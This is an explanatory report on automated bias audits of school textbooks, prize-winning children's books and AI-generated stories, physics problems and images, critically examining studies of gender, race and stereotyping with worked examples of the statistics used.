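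Word counts can misrepresent how many female and male characters a book has. A story about one girl may contain "she" a hundred times and mention thirty boys only once, as "the boys." To count characters, a program has to link each pronoun to the person it refers to, a task called coreference resolution. In "Maria lent her brother a map, and he thanked her," the program should find two people and link "he" to the brother and "her" to Maria.

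Linking pronouns to people can also show the sex of characters identified only by their jobs, as in "The engineer checked her drawings." But linking programs learn from ordinary writing. If most engineers in that writing are men, a program may attach "her" to another woman in the paragraph, and the audit would then miss the characters who defy the stereotype.

Other programs, called dependency parsers, work out the grammar of each sentence. In "The clever girl built a raft while her father slept," a parser attaches "clever" and "built" to the girl and "slept" to the father. The auditor can then list the adjectives and verbs that go with each sex and look them up in a lexicon, a list of thousands of words that people have rated for qualities such as power or activity. These people did not know any character's sex when they rated the words, which removes one weakness of the 1970s audits. However,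 each word has the same rating in every context, so a woman who orders lunch scores as highly as one who orders troops into battle.

### Word embeddings

Word embeddings measure looser associations. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Crawfurd and colleagues used a program called Word2vec, which learns the numbers by repeatedly predicting a word from its neighbors. Their version gave each word 300 numbers.

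Auditors compare two words by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To find out whether a word leans male or female, they calculate:

association score = mean cosine similarity with the female words − mean cosine similarity with the male words

Suppose each word is represented by a vector of only two numbers, with "leader" at (0.6, 0.8) and "woman" at (0.96, 0.28). All the vectors in this example have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two words is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For "leader" and "woman," it is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80.

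| Word | Its numbers | Similarity to "leader" |
|---|---|---|
| she | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| woman | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| he | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| man | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

The mean is 0.70 for the female words and 0.88 for the male words, so the score is −0.18 and "leader" leans male.

Scores of this kind need a great deal of text. Crawfurd and colleagues followed advice to use at least 1.5 million words, and only ten of their 34 countries had that many. Their average book has about 30,000 words, so reaching the minimum would take about 50 books. An editor can therefore use an embedding to assess bias across a country's textbooks or a large publisher's list, but not in a single book.

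A word embedding captures which words appear in similar contexts, but not what the sentences assert. "Women could not become judges" and "Women became judges" both place "women" near "judges."

### Textbooks from 34 countries

Between September 2020 and February 2022, Crawfurd and colleagues visited the website of every education ministry in the world and downloaded the English-language learning materials. Many ministries had put books online for pupils studying at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. The team also searched other websites for books from large countries where English is an official language. They ended up with 1,255 books containing 37.2 million words.

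Male words outnumbered female words by 178,142 to 82,113, or more than two to one. Long books count for more in these totals and tended to have a smaller share of female words, so the typical book was less lopsided. Male words were more common in 28 of the 34 countries.

These figures leave out first names because the program that identified them made too many mistakes. With names included, the totals were 232,502 male words and 128,970 female ones. The difference is 54,360 male names and 46,857 female names, so about 46% of the names were female, compared with 32% of the other words. In a check of five books, 78% of the words that the program took for male names were names, but only 65% of those it took for female names were. Correcting for this lowers the female share of names to about 42%, still much closer to half than the share for other words. One possible reason is that authors and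 editors can easily balance the names in an exercise, while the other words remain mostly male because they include references to kings, prophets and "man" in the sense of humanity. Religious studies and the humanities had the lowest shares of female words.

To study occupations, the program looked for sentences containing both a job title and a gendered word. Of the 20 most common occupations, only nurses and domestic help appeared more often with female words. This result adds less than it seems to, because male words were twice as common overall, so most jobs would appear more often with male words even if authors gave women and men jobs at the same rate. The method also counts "he went to the doctor" as a male doctor. The evidence is limited too, with only about four pairings of a job with a male word per book.

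In books from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, 6 of the 15 most common occupations leaned female or were roughly even, whereas in South Asian books, 14 of the 15 leaned male.

The adjectives most strongly associated with women and girls included "married," "beautiful" and "quiet," while "powerful," "rich" and "wise" were associated with men and boys. The verbs associated with women and girls included "bake" and "cook," and those associated with men and boys included "rule" and "order." The female list also included the verb "shoe," which is probably a parsing error.

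Averaged over all the verbs and adjectives, however, the differences between male and female characters were small. Words attached to male characters scored 0.04 standard deviations higher for activity and 0.08 higher for dominance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen male word would be more dominant than a randomly chosen female one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Female characters were also just as likely as male ones to be the subject of a sentence. The paper's statement that women and girls are "portrayed as more passive" is therefore true only in a very weak sense. Luff's coders, by contrast, judged a far larger share of female characters than of male ones to be passive. The American school readers in her study were older and may have been more biased, but a lexicon is also bad at detecting passivity, because a sentence about a girl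 waiting to be rescued can still be full of energetic verbs.

The embeddings showed a clearer pattern. Every word on the lists for home and appearance was associated with women, and nearly every word for work and achievement was associated with men. "Leader," "authority" and "powerful" had the strongest male associations, and "wedding," "slim" and "cousins" had the strongest female ones. The team retrained the program on 50 random resamplings of the sentences to see how much the scores varied.

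The comparisons between countries are weaker. After adjustments for subject, grade and length, fewer than a third of the gendered words were female in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and South Sudan. But the tables in the *Sexist textbooks* working paper show that Afghanistan contributed only nine books, all for one subject. Nigeria, which stood out for word ratings that strongly favored men, contributed 11, also for one subject. A book's country explained only about 8% of the variation in its share of female words.

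Countries that gave women more legal rights tended to have a larger share of female words in their books. Scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of these rights went with a share 5 to 6 percentage points higher, even among countries with similar incomes. Crawfurd and colleagues reasonably treat the link mainly as a sign that their measure picks up something real, and they do not claim that either causes the other.

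### Texas history textbooks

In *Content Analysis of Textbooks via Natural Language Processing* (2020), Lucy, Demszky and colleagues applied similar tools to 15 American history textbooks widely used in Texas schools between 2015 and 2017. The books rarely discussed Latino people, although just over half of the state's public school pupils were Hispanic. The famous people they mentioned most often were nearly all white men. Marcus read 48 textbooks in 1960, so automation made this analysis more detailed but not larger.

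The researchers also found that the books described black people as doing things that a lexicon associates with little power or agency, meaning control over events. This could be a serious fault, like the one an NAACP reviewer found in Detroit's history textbook. But an honest chapter on slavery has to describe people being bought, sold and punished. A textbook's score would rise if it described how enslaved people resisted and escaped, which would make it a better book, but it would also rise if the book falsely described them as free to do as they liked.

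The results for women are similarly ambiguous. The embeddings associated women with home and work. An association with work might mean that the heroines have jobs if the book is a novel, but in a history textbook it may come from a few passages about women entering factories in wartime, while the author takes men's work for granted and doesn't comment on it.

### Race, gender and skin color in prize-winning books

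Adukia and colleagues studied both the pictures and the text in 1,130 children's books that won or were runners-up for American awards between 1923 and 2019. They compared two main collections. The "Mainstream" books came from the Newbery and Caldecott awards, the country's oldest prizes for children's books. The "Diversity" books came from awards that highlight particular groups, such as the Coretta Scott King award for African American authors and illustrators. In Seattle's public libraries, people borrowed the Mainstream books about four times as often as other children's books.

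The image-analysis program first detected faces. Existing face detectors were trained on photographs, but more than 80% of the images in a sample from these books were illustrations, so the team trained a new detector on 5,403 drawn faces. In tests, it found 77% of the faces, and 7% of its detections were not faces.

A second program outlined the skin on each face and sorted its pixels into five groups of similar color. It dropped the two smallest groups, which were often shadows or highlights, and averaged the rest to get a score from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest). The program worked on 81% of the roughly 54,000 faces.

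Characters in the Mainstream books had lighter skin than those in the Diversity books, even when the program assigned them to the same race. Characters with darker skin slowly became more common. By the 2010s, the mix of lighter, medium and darker skin in the Mainstream books was similar to that in the Diversity books of the 1970s.

More than 90% of the famous people mentioned in the text of the Mainstream books were white, and more than 85% were male. The five people mentioned in the most books were all white men, with George Washington first. Even in the collection that honors books about women and girls, the top three were John F. Kennedy, Martin Luther King and Jimmy Carter.

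In every other collection, 34% to 45% of the gendered words were female, but females generally made up a larger share of the faces. In the Mainstream books, that share ranged from 39% to 51% over the decades. Adukia and colleagues suggest that some authors and illustrators added women and girls to the pictures without giving them much part in the story, which would be a form of tokenism. This would be the opposite of the pattern in the mathematics series of the late 1970s, where the words improved before the drawings did.

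Errors in classifying faces could explain part of this gap. The program that classified sex, race and age was trained on photographs, so it was probably less accurate on drawings. Random errors push the measured share of female characters toward half. For example, if 36% of the drawn characters are female and the program gets the sex wrong for one in five female faces and one in five male faces, it will report that about 42% are female (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2).

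Random errors cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the books honored for portraying women and girls, 71% of the faces but only 56% of the gendered words were female, and random errors would have made the figure for faces too low. A program that tended to mistake drawn boys for girls could still produce both results. To check for this, the researchers would need people to label the sex of the faces in a random sample of the drawings.

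The findings about age are the least convincing. The program classified only 3% to 19% of the faces as children, depending on the collection, which is surprisingly few for children's books. The team defends this result by pointing to the text, where adult terms like "mother" and "king" outnumbered words like "girl" and "son." But the word count misses a young heroine whom the author calls only "Ellen" and "she," while it includes her mother every time the word "mother" appears. The face count and the word count may both undercount children, for different reasons.

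The team also reports that children had lighter skin than adults. They acknowledge that the program might be more likely to classify a light-skinned face as a child's, which would make the result partly circular.

These problems are smaller when a program learns from pictures like those it will audit. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* describes a program that learned from images of skin diseases and then examined four medical textbooks. Only 10.5% of the books' skin images showed brown or black skin. Such underrepresentation could do more direct harm in medical textbooks than in storybooks, because doctors who have seldom seen a disease on dark skin may fail to recognize it.

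### Books for children under five

In *What Might Books Be Teaching Young Children About Gender?* (2022), the psychologist Molly Lewis and her colleagues studied 247 popular books for children aged five and under. Adults rated how feminine or masculine individual words seemed, and the researchers analyzed which words appeared near one another. Crawfurd and colleagues note that many of the books contained stereotypes, such as girls being better at reading and boys at math.

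Katharine Block's team tested the same pair of stereotypes in its storybook experiment, so the two studies complement each other unusually well. Picture books rarely state that boys are better at math, and someone reading them one at a time might miss a pattern spread thinly over hundreds of stories. But the 247 books together contain only about 200,000 words, far below the minimum that Crawfurd's team adopted for embeddings, so the strength of any one association is uncertain.

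### Which books, and which people

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Crawfurd and colleagues could study only English-language books that were free online. In most of the countries they studied, the government supplies textbooks directly to schools, so many pupils probably do use the books in the sample. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, private companies publish the textbooks and have little reason to give them away, so the free ones may differ from those used in classrooms, and adding more free books would not correct this.

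*Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (Liu, 2025) examined English textbooks for grades 7 to 9 from about two dozen countries and regions. Liu found some of the books by asking local people which ones schools used. Of the short segments into which Liu divided the text, 4,764 had a male word and 3,740 had a female one, a much smaller gap than in *Sexist textbooks*. The two audits differ in their countries, subjects and counting rules, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to any one of these. In phrases like "boys and girls," the male word came first 247 times and the female word 183 times.

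Automated audits also rely on rough signs of a person's identity. Adukia and colleagues classified each first name as male or female according to which sex was more common among Americans with that name. About 9% of Americans named Cameron are female, so the program counted every Cameron as male, including any girls. None of the programs had a category for characters who are neither male nor female. Race is even harder to identify, because authors often mention it only when a character is not white. People had to look up the race of famous figures by hand, and the team found that coders' own identities affected how they classified the race of characters in pictures.

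### Agreement with human coders

A program applies its rules in the same way to every book, which no team of human coders can do, but it also repeats the same mistakes. Adukia and colleagues argue that comparisons between collections are still fair because any errors are the same in both. That is true only if the books are alike in the ways that cause errors. For example, a program trained on photographs will be more accurate on a collection that has more of them.

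The researchers checked their programs against people less than one might expect. Adukia's team had coders examine the 30 stories and poems in the third-grade reader and reported similar broad patterns, with more male characters than female ones and few with dark skin. The two methods could still have disagreed about many individual characters. Crawfurd's team checked names in five books but gave no comparable accuracy figure for occupations, the measure most likely to be wrong. Human auditors have long reported how often two coders agree, and researchers could calculate the same figure for a program and a human coder.

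The tools are also changing quickly. *Parsing, Lexical Analyses*, a set of Stanford University course slides, calls the Texas study an "old paper" because it came out before ChatGPT. Language models can now read a whole passage and answer questions about it, though they need the same checks.

### What close reading still finds

Large audits are best at finding patterns too faint or too slow for a reader to notice, such as the gradual darkening of characters' skin over a century of picture books. Other researchers can rerun them with different word lists, and publishers can run them on drafts. The danger is that an editor could then quickly raise the share of female words to 50% just by changing names and pronouns.

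Stereotypes can even raise a book's share of female words. Home economics had the largest share of any subject in the 34 countries. Crawfurd and colleagues reproduce a page from a Pakistani textbook that tells seventh-graders how "you can help your mother" with the housework, and each "mother" on the page raises the book's female share.

Counts of famous people have the same limitation. Martin Luther King appears in more Diversity books than any other famous person, but a program that counts names would rate a good biography of him no higher than the evasive one that the Wisconsin reviewers criticized.

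Human coders also still do much of the plot analysis. *Gender Roles in Chinese Children’s Picture Books*, from August 2026, looked at covers, protagonists and what the characters did, and found that male characters more often drove the story. A girl can appear on every page and speak half of the words while a boy makes all the decisions. Researchers could combine the two methods by having a program pick out the books with the most unusual scores, then reading those along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how often the program had passed a book that a careful reader would reject.

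## What audits find in AI-written stories and problems

A printed textbook has fixed contents that auditors can count, but a language model writes a different story each time a teacher asks for one. Auditors therefore send the same request many times and treat the results as a sample of what teachers would get. When the request gives no details about the pupil, any class might receive any of the stories, so this sample is the closest equivalent to a printed book. The results apply only to the models and wording that the auditors used, and companies often replace their models.

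### Talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal for up to three sentences. The story opened with the animal announcing where it had to go, as in "I must go to the river." The researchers used seven animals and four destinations (a river, a farm, a kitchen and a store). They ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three settings of "temperature," which controls how random a model's output is, and collected 23,800 stories. A program then found the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own hand labels for 200 of the stories.

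Talking animals are a good test because they are common in children's books and nothing in the opening hints at their sex. According to Finkley and colleagues, Janice McCabe's team found that female human characters became steadily more common in twentieth-century children's books, while female animals did not.

The animal was male in 40.6% of the AI-written stories and female in 2.2%. In the other 57.2% it had no gender, because the model wrote "it" or kept repeating "the bear." Of the 10,186 animals with a gender, 513 were female, or about 5%.

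Walsh had earlier given almost the same opening to 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, without telling them that the study was about gender. They made the animal male in 39.9% of their stories and female in 13.4%, so about 25% of their gendered animals were female. These readers wrote only about the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% female, so about 8% of the gendered animals were female. The readers' 25% is a rough benchmark because they were volunteers with a chance of winning merchandise, and it is still only half of the 50% that equal shares would require.

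### Whether neutral wording erases female characters

Finkley and colleagues argue that a model that avoids gender may look fair while female characters disappear. They suspect that developers use neutral wording to counteract known bias. If neutral wording were the main reason female characters disappear, the models that used it most should have the smallest share of females among animals with a gender. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows no such pattern.

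| Source of stories | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

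OLMo3 avoided gender most often and came closest to the human balance when it did use "he" or "she." GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and had one of the worst balances. Only Mistral's model fits the argument well. It produced nine female animals, all cats, in 4,200 stories.

The results for dogs also count against the argument. In the river stories, the models were less neutral than people, leaving 36% of dogs without a gender compared with 43% for people. Yet across all settings, only 19 of the models' 3,400 dogs (0.6%) were female, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in the survey. Neutral wording cannot explain that gap, because the models wrote "he" almost every time they gave a dog a gender.

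The argument works better for cats. About 273 of the 3,400 cat stories had a female cat, and these cats made up 53% of all the female animals. The models left 82% of cats without a gender, but about 44% of the rest were female, a larger share than in the survey. If the models had given cats a gender as often as people did, with the same 44% female, about 21% of the cats would have been female instead of 8%. But this would have raised the share of all stories with a female animal only from 2.2% to about 4%.

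There is a reasonable case for neutral wording. A child can imagine a bear called "it" as a girl, a boy or neither, and the story avoids stereotypes such as the timid girl. Neutral wording also reduced the share of male animals. If the models had given every animal a gender, in the same proportions as the animals that did have one, about 95% would have been male instead of 41%. Finkley and colleagues accept that neutral language can be inclusive, but they point out that only two of the 23,800 stories used "they," a pronoun that many non-binary people use, for a single animal.

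Calling the bear "it" does little for girls if most children assume that the bear is male. Finkley and colleagues did not test whether they do. Neutral wording is also harder to keep up in a longer story about children, who can't be called "it."

It is not clear that developers caused the neutral wording. Tarleton Gillespie, whom Finkley and colleagues cite, also saw models avoid gender and thought the companies had almost certainly intervened. *We Don't Talk About That*, by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, describes related behavior in Swedish and English stories, where the models treated dominant identities as the default and could treat talk of identity as inappropriate. But people also left nearly half of the animals without a gender, which is normal in English. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not adjusted how their models write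 about animals, which fits poorly with their later suggestion that such an adjustment produced the neutral wording.

An auditor could ask the model to state each character's gender. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) includes prompts that require the story to mention the main character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Such prompts prevent missing data, but few teachers would write them, and they may change which character the model writes about.

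### More women, described differently

Stories and biographies about people at work show the opposite imbalance. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 prompts that didn't specify gender and asked them to describe people in 63 occupations. On average, the models described more women than men, and a larger share of women than the American workforce has, even in jobs that men dominate. The two newer models described a higher share of women than GPT-3.5 did.

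*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports the same tendency in ten models, which typically made 65% to more than 80% of their characters female. In 35 of the 106 occupations studied, at least 80% of the stories had a female character, while only five occupations were as heavily male. Characters in jobs that people see as neutral or slightly masculine, such as lawyer, were often mostly female.

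These figures match neither equal shares nor the actual workforce, so if companies were trying to correct the old bias, they overcorrected. Spillner, whose study of ChatGPT stories Finkley and colleagues summarize, found too many women in some traditionally male jobs, which challenges stereotypes, but also in traditionally female ones, which reinforces them. Mickel and colleagues also found more jobs that were 90% to 100% female than workforce figures would predict. They infer that if companies made a correction, they did it by adding women everywhere, but the companies have not disclosed enough about their training to confirm that they made one.

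The surplus of women does not appear in every audit. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) collected 360 ChatGPT stories about nine occupations, with requests sent from Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh. Women were the main characters in 172 (48%), and 38 of the 40 construction workers were men. Part of the difference may come from the choice of occupations, since a list of nine can easily include more male-dominated jobs. Still, teachers can't assume a model will write mostly about women.

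Mickel and colleagues also compared how the models described women and men. For each occupation, they collected at least 100 descriptions of women and 100 of men, all from requests that did not specify gender. They identified the words that were significantly more common for one sex and removed the pronouns. They then used word embeddings to compare the remaining words with those from requests that specified a woman or a man.

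In every occupation and model that could be compared, descriptions of women written without a specified gender resembled those written when the prompt asked for a woman, and the same was true for men. This would not happen if a model wrote a standard description of an engineer and then picked a pronoun at random. GPT-4o-mini's distinctive words for engineers included "empowered" and "young" for women, and "startup" and "technical" for men. Across many occupations, words related to empathy, yoga, passion and advocacy were associated with women, and words related to sports with men. The resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, so the differences in description had grown along with the number of women.

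Descriptions of women also contained more words like "inspire" and "awards." Mickel and colleagues object that such praise attributes success to individual effort and ignores the obstacles women face. The Wisconsin reviewers of 1972 criticized books about black characters for the same fault, which they called "bootstrap."

These differences are real, but their size is hard to judge. With hundreds of descriptions per occupation, a difference in word use can be statistically significant yet too small for a pupil to notice in one biography. The researchers also report that about 90% of their groups of related words leaned clearly toward one sex, but this adds little evidence because they had selected words that differed between the sexes.

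They warn that adding more women could spread harmful portrayals. That is possible, but a biography of an empathetic woman engineer still shows a woman doing engineering, and the realistic alternative may be a biography of a man. Experiments with printed stories suggest that such examples can widen children's ideas of what women do. A stronger concern is that a company could cite the number of women as proof that it had dealt with bias.

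Printed textbooks with equal numbers of male and female characters have often given jobs to more of one sex than the other. The audits of AI-written stories can't show whether those stories do the same, because the requests named an occupation for every main character. Auditors would need to request stories about, say, a family or a town, and count how many male and female characters have jobs.

### Star students and struggling students

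The largest audit of stories about learners tested older models and found much cruder stereotypes. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 short texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examined the 150,000 set in classrooms. Half of these came from requests for a story about an American student who excels in a subject, and half from requests for one about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student." None of the requests mentioned race or gender.

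The researchers estimated race from first names, using the races that Florida voters with those names had reported. For example, about 72% of the voters named Maria were Hispanic, and 88% of those named John were white. The counts below cover all five models.

| Name | Student who excels | Star mentor | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
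| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |

In 75,000 AI-written stories about a mentor and a struggling student, Maria was the struggling student in about 18% and the mentor in about 0.5%. The researchers call this pattern subordination, meaning that a group appears mostly in the weaker role. An auditor who only counted Hispanic names would have found many and missed the pattern. In one of Claude's stories, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, her native language, until John tutors her.

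The second category, erasure, is close to what textbook auditors call omission. Only 47 of the 150,000 stories mentioned Native Americans, and more than three quarters of those stories treated them as a historical subject that someone else was studying. American textbooks had the same fault in 1949. In Stanford HAI's interview *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?*, Faye-Marie Vassel added that when a Native American student did succeed, the models used phrases like "against all odds," implying that success was unusual for the group.

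The third problem is stereotyping, including flattering stereotypes. PaLM 2 wrote 52 stories with a character named Priya, and she was the star in all of them. Of the 68 Priya stories that Vassel and colleagues analyzed, 46 were about STEM subjects, although only five of the 15 subjects were STEM. Asian American reviewers objected to the same "model minority" portrayal in children's books in 1976. In another common plot, a white student rescued a struggling classmate named Jamal or Carlos.

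The models partly reversed the old school readers' picture of girls as helpless. In the AI-written classroom stories, white girls were about four times as likely to be star students as struggling ones. Auditors need to look at sex and race together, because an average for all girls would hide the difference between Maria and Sarah.

The wording of the requests may have exaggerated the gap. The requests described only the star student as "American", which could have prompted a model to make the struggling student a newcomer. A request for two American students might have produced fewer Marias who had just arrived from Mexico, although a model that contrasts "American" with "Maria" is still relying on a stereotype. This explanation works less well for Jamal, an established African American name.

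Some of the exact ratios in these papers also mean little because one of the counts is close to zero. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star only once. Two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut the ratio from 1,380 to 460. The direction of the bias is still beyond doubt.

Vassel and colleagues also claim that Maria was underrepresented in STEM because only 30% of her stories were about STEM subjects. But those subjects made up a third of the requests, so 30% is close to the expected share. They applied this baseline to Priya and should have applied it to Maria too. They also quoted the most egregious stories, which show how bad the output could be but not what was typical. They did not give the stories to pupils, so their warnings about harm rest on earlier experiments with stereotypes.

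### Whether newer models differ

Companies have since replaced all five of these models. Later audits suggest that the racial mix of characters has changed a great deal, at least in texts about work. Martha Dimgba and colleagues, in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo overrepresented people of Asian and Pacific Islander descent and underrepresented people of African or Hispanic descent. In the 2023 classroom stories, white students were the overrepresented group.

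Van der Linden and colleagues (2025) had four models create descriptions of workers. The models underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and overrepresented Hispanic and Asian workers. The two audits had different results for Hispanic people, possibly because they used different models and occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues also found that nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, so Hispanic workers still appeared in a stereotyped role even though they were overrepresented overall.

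Audits of models from 2026 still find stereotypes in open-ended stories. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that six of the 23 models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, associated low income with being an immigrant. Its test differs from pairing a star with a struggling student, so it can't show whether Maria is now the star more often. The simplest way to find out would be to send the 2023 requests to current models, along with a version that calls both students American.

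Newer models are not always fairer by the same measure. In the animal stories, 65% of GPT-5.1's characters were male, compared with 40% of GPT-4o's, and the female share fell from 2.8% to 1.8%. In the same period, other auditors found a surplus of women in stories about work. Developers may have concentrated on the kinds of text that critics had already examined, as textbook publishers did when they added heroines but left the boys unchanged. This is only a guess, but it suggests auditors should include subjects that nobody has recently criticized.

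### Physics problems

The bias in exercises can be in what happens to the characters. Paul, in *Who Gets To Do Physics?*, examined 600 introductory physics problems written by Grok 4, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts named one of six kinds of people: a CEO, a physicist, a high school teacher, a nurse, a construction worker or a migrant worker. Paul coded each problem on five dimensions:

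- hazard presence: whether the situation was dangerous
- hazard type: what the danger was, such as electrocution or a burn
- agency role: whether the person acted or had something happen to them
- cognitive role: what part the person played in the thinking
- object ownership: whether the wording made an object the person's own

The physics was sound, but hazards were concentrated in the problems about construction workers and migrant workers. Electrocution, burns, radiation and exposure to heat or chemicals were especially common in the problems about migrant workers. In one in eight of those problems, the worker was the passive victim of an accident, which never happened in the problems about the physicist, the teacher or the CEO. Possessive phrases such as "her car" were used almost exclusively for the CEO.

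The prompts named the person's work, so Paul measured how the models treat people whom the teacher has asked to include. This is useful because a teacher who wants more varied characters would probably write prompts of this kind. The study doesn't show whom the models would include if the prompt left the choice open. A teacher who asks only for "ten problems about forces" might get no migrant workers at all.

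Some of the hazards are realistic, since construction is dangerous and a building site is a plausible setting for a problem about a falling brick. "Migrant worker" also differs from the other labels because it describes someone who has moved to find work without specifying the job, and in ordinary English it already suggests poorly paid manual labor. The models' output may therefore reflect the phrase more than any fact about a job.

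The accidents are harder to excuse as realism. Physicists handle high voltages and radioactive material, so realistic problems would sometimes put them at risk too. If the 600 problems were divided equally, each kind of person had 100. If accidents had been as common for physicists as for migrant workers, about a dozen physicists would have had one. None did, which is very unlikely to be chance. Realism is even less of an excuse for the differences in ownership, since migrant workers and nurses own phones, bicycles and cars like anyone else.

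As with the mathematics series that Barbara Steele examined in the 1970s, counting characters would not reveal the bias. A class could get problems with equal numbers of CEOs and migrant workers in which the CEOs calculate the speed of their own cars and the migrant workers get electric shocks. A teacher can correct this more easily than a publisher could in the 1970s, by giving the car to the migrant worker or the electric shock to the physicist.

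### Pictures

Teachers can also use AI to illustrate worksheets, but recent audits of AI images have mostly examined portraits of workers rather than classroom scenes. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the image generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job's name. The 11 included nurse, hairdresser, flight attendant and teacher. Official American figures exist for eight of the 11, and women hold at least 74% of the jobs in each of the eight except newscaster.

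An image generator can exaggerate a real difference if it always draws the majority sex. About 79% of American elementary and middle school teachers are women. If every picture of a teacher shows a woman, pupils never see the 21% who are men. The same rule would leave women out of pictures of every job in which they are a minority.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares how four generations of image models depict people in various occupations. Average bias partly decreased, but the results became more sensitive to prompt wording. Two teachers who describe the same scene in slightly different words may therefore get images of quite different people, and an audit that uses a single wording may not predict either result.

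The text and pictures on an AI-made worksheet could also be biased in opposite directions. In several audits of AI-written text, most of the workers were women, while Midjourney drew mostly men. The drawings in some mathematics series of the late 1970s also lagged behind the text in reducing bias, but a teacher with an image generator can replace a picture in seconds.

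## AI-written materials that change with the pupil

Every child who opens a printed reader sees the same page, but an AI system may write different material depending on the name, sex or disability a parent or teacher gives for the child. Each version can look acceptable alone because the bias lies in the difference between them, and a teacher who asks for one worksheet for one pupil has no other version to compare it with.

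### The matched-prompt test

Auditors look for such differences with matched-prompt tests, in which they send a model two requests that differ in only one detail about the child. Even identical requests would produce different outputs, so auditors send each request many times and compare the two sets of outputs.

If requests differ only in one detail about the pupil, and the gap between the resulting materials is too large to be chance, that detail must have caused it. Statisticians who compare equally able test takers can rarely be so sure, because people with the same score still differ in other ways.

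The test can't show which version is better, or whether the difference harms anyone. It also misses any bias that both versions share. A model that made every hero male, whether the story was for a daughter or a son, would pass, and only an audit of stories with no stated recipient would expose it. When the test uses names, an auditor can't tell whether the model responded to race or income, because a name like "Lakeesha" may suggest both.

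### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, ran a matched-prompt test of children's stories. In each prompt, a storyteller, such as a grandmother or an uncle, asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son. The researchers used 12 storytellers and 35 countries of family origin, and asked 16 models for five stories for each combination of storyteller, country, and daughter or son. They had 62,873 stories after removing refusals and failed outputs.

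They then counted words from published dictionaries. Agency words concern initiative and achievement, while communion words concern warmth and care for others. To compare the two sets of stories, they used the log-rate ratio:

log-rate ratio = ln(rate in stories for sons / rate in stories for daughters)

A log ratio of zero means that the words are equally common in both sets, and a positive one means that they are more common in stories for sons. The scale is symmetric, so a rate twice as high in stories for sons gives +0.69 and a rate half as high gives −0.69. For agency words, the log ratio is ln(34.88 / 32.14), or about 0.082, which means that they are 8.5% more common in stories for sons. The percentages below are also adjusted for differences in the mix of models, storytellers and countries.

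| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The last row shows why a percentage needs a count beside it. Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 such words.

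The differences are too small for a parent to detect in a single story. Based on the totals, an average story had about 186 words. Stories for daughters averaged about 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words, while stories for sons averaged about 6.5 and 8.6. If the counts varied as independent random events do, a son's story would have more agency words than a daughter's only about 56% of the time, with ties split evenly.

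But the pattern was consistent. The ratio of agency words to communion words was higher for sons in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, though in one of them this could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the models, both differences also had the same direction for every storyteller and every country. The gap was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models tested, where the ratio was about 50% higher for sons, compared with 16% for all the models together.

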